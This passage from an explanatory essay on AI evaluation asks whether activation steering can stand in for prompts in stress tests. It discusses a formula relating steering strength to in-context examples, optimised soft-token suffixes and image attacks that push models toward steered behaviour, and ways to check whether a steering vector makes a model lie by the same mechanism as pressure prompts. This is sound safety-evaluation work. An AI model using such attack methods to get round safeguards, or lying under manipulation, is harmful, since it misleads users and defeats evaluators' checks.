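Suppose b = −6, s = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds, because √36 = 6. Steering with α = 1 raises the starting point to −4, so 16 examples are enough. With α = 3, the model reaches even odds without any examples.

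To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. They used examples and steering vectors for five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answer probabilities. The formula failed at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some other models.

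If a similar formula held for refusal or lying, evaluators could use it to convert an internal push into an equivalent prompt, and report, for example, that a certain push has the same effect as 20 examples. But the formula describes average answers to simple questions when the prompt contains examples that directly demonstrate the behavior. A user who wants a model to lie on one important occasion may have no equivalent set of examples.

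Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent, because no set of examples reproduces the steered states. The formula predicts only how often the model gives a certain answer, so this objection doesn't count against it. But the two groups disagree about the mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples and steering move the model's representation toward the same concept. If so, one might expect more examples to bring the activations closer to the steered ones, but Mishra and colleagues found that the distance increased or barely changed.

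A long list of examples also changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so the total distance can grow even if the activations move as predicted along the steering vector. Measuring movement along the vector separately would better test the disagreement.

### Images and audio

The theorem concerns text prompts, but many models also accept images or audio, which vary almost continuously. In the image attacks by Carlini and colleagues, an encoder turned the picture into vectors that the language model processed much like tokens. These vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, so an attacker has more freedom when choosing an image than when choosing words. The researchers expected audio to create similar vulnerabilities.

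In Akar's thesis, at half the usual steering strength, suffixes made of real tokens produced German answers to 53% of prompts on Gemma and 80% on Qwen. Suffixes made of freely adjustable vectors did so for 97% and 93%. Replacing each free vector with the nearest real token removed the effect completely. Mishra and colleagues, however, could not reproduce steered answers with up to 15 free vectors. Their search aimed to match the wording of the answers instead of the activations.

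Images do not give an attacker full control either. Pixels have a limited number of brightness levels, so the set of digital images is finite, though vastly larger than the set of short prompts. The encoder also restricts which vectors can reach the language model, and an image directly affects only some token positions. An evaluator could test how much images narrow the gap by optimizing one to match steered activations, as Akar did with text.

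### What a stress test needs

The theorem rules out only a prompt producing the same state as a perturbation, and no common use of a stress test requires that. If attackers can edit the activations directly, as they can with an open model, the failure matters even if no prompt can cause it. An evaluator who wants to certify a class of prompts needs nearby states for the inclusion argument to apply.

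To warn that users could cause a particular failure, an evaluator needs evidence that some prompt produces the same behavior. The most direct evidence is such a prompt. The evaluator could look for one by trying to reproduce the steered activations, adding examples to prompts, or using standard attacks. If none of these works, the steered failure is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't establish that users are at risk. Ranking models doesn't require a matching prompt for each failure, only a correlation between the models' results on perturbation tests and on prompt tests.

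Even if a perturbation and a prompt produce the same misbehavior, that doesn't show they have the same cause, because an honesty vector might make a model lie through a mechanism that no pressure prompt uses. To check, an evaluator could measure whether prompts that make the model lie also move its activations along that vector, and whether blocking this movement makes it honest again. The prompted and perturbed states would only need to be close in the directions that affect whether the model lies.
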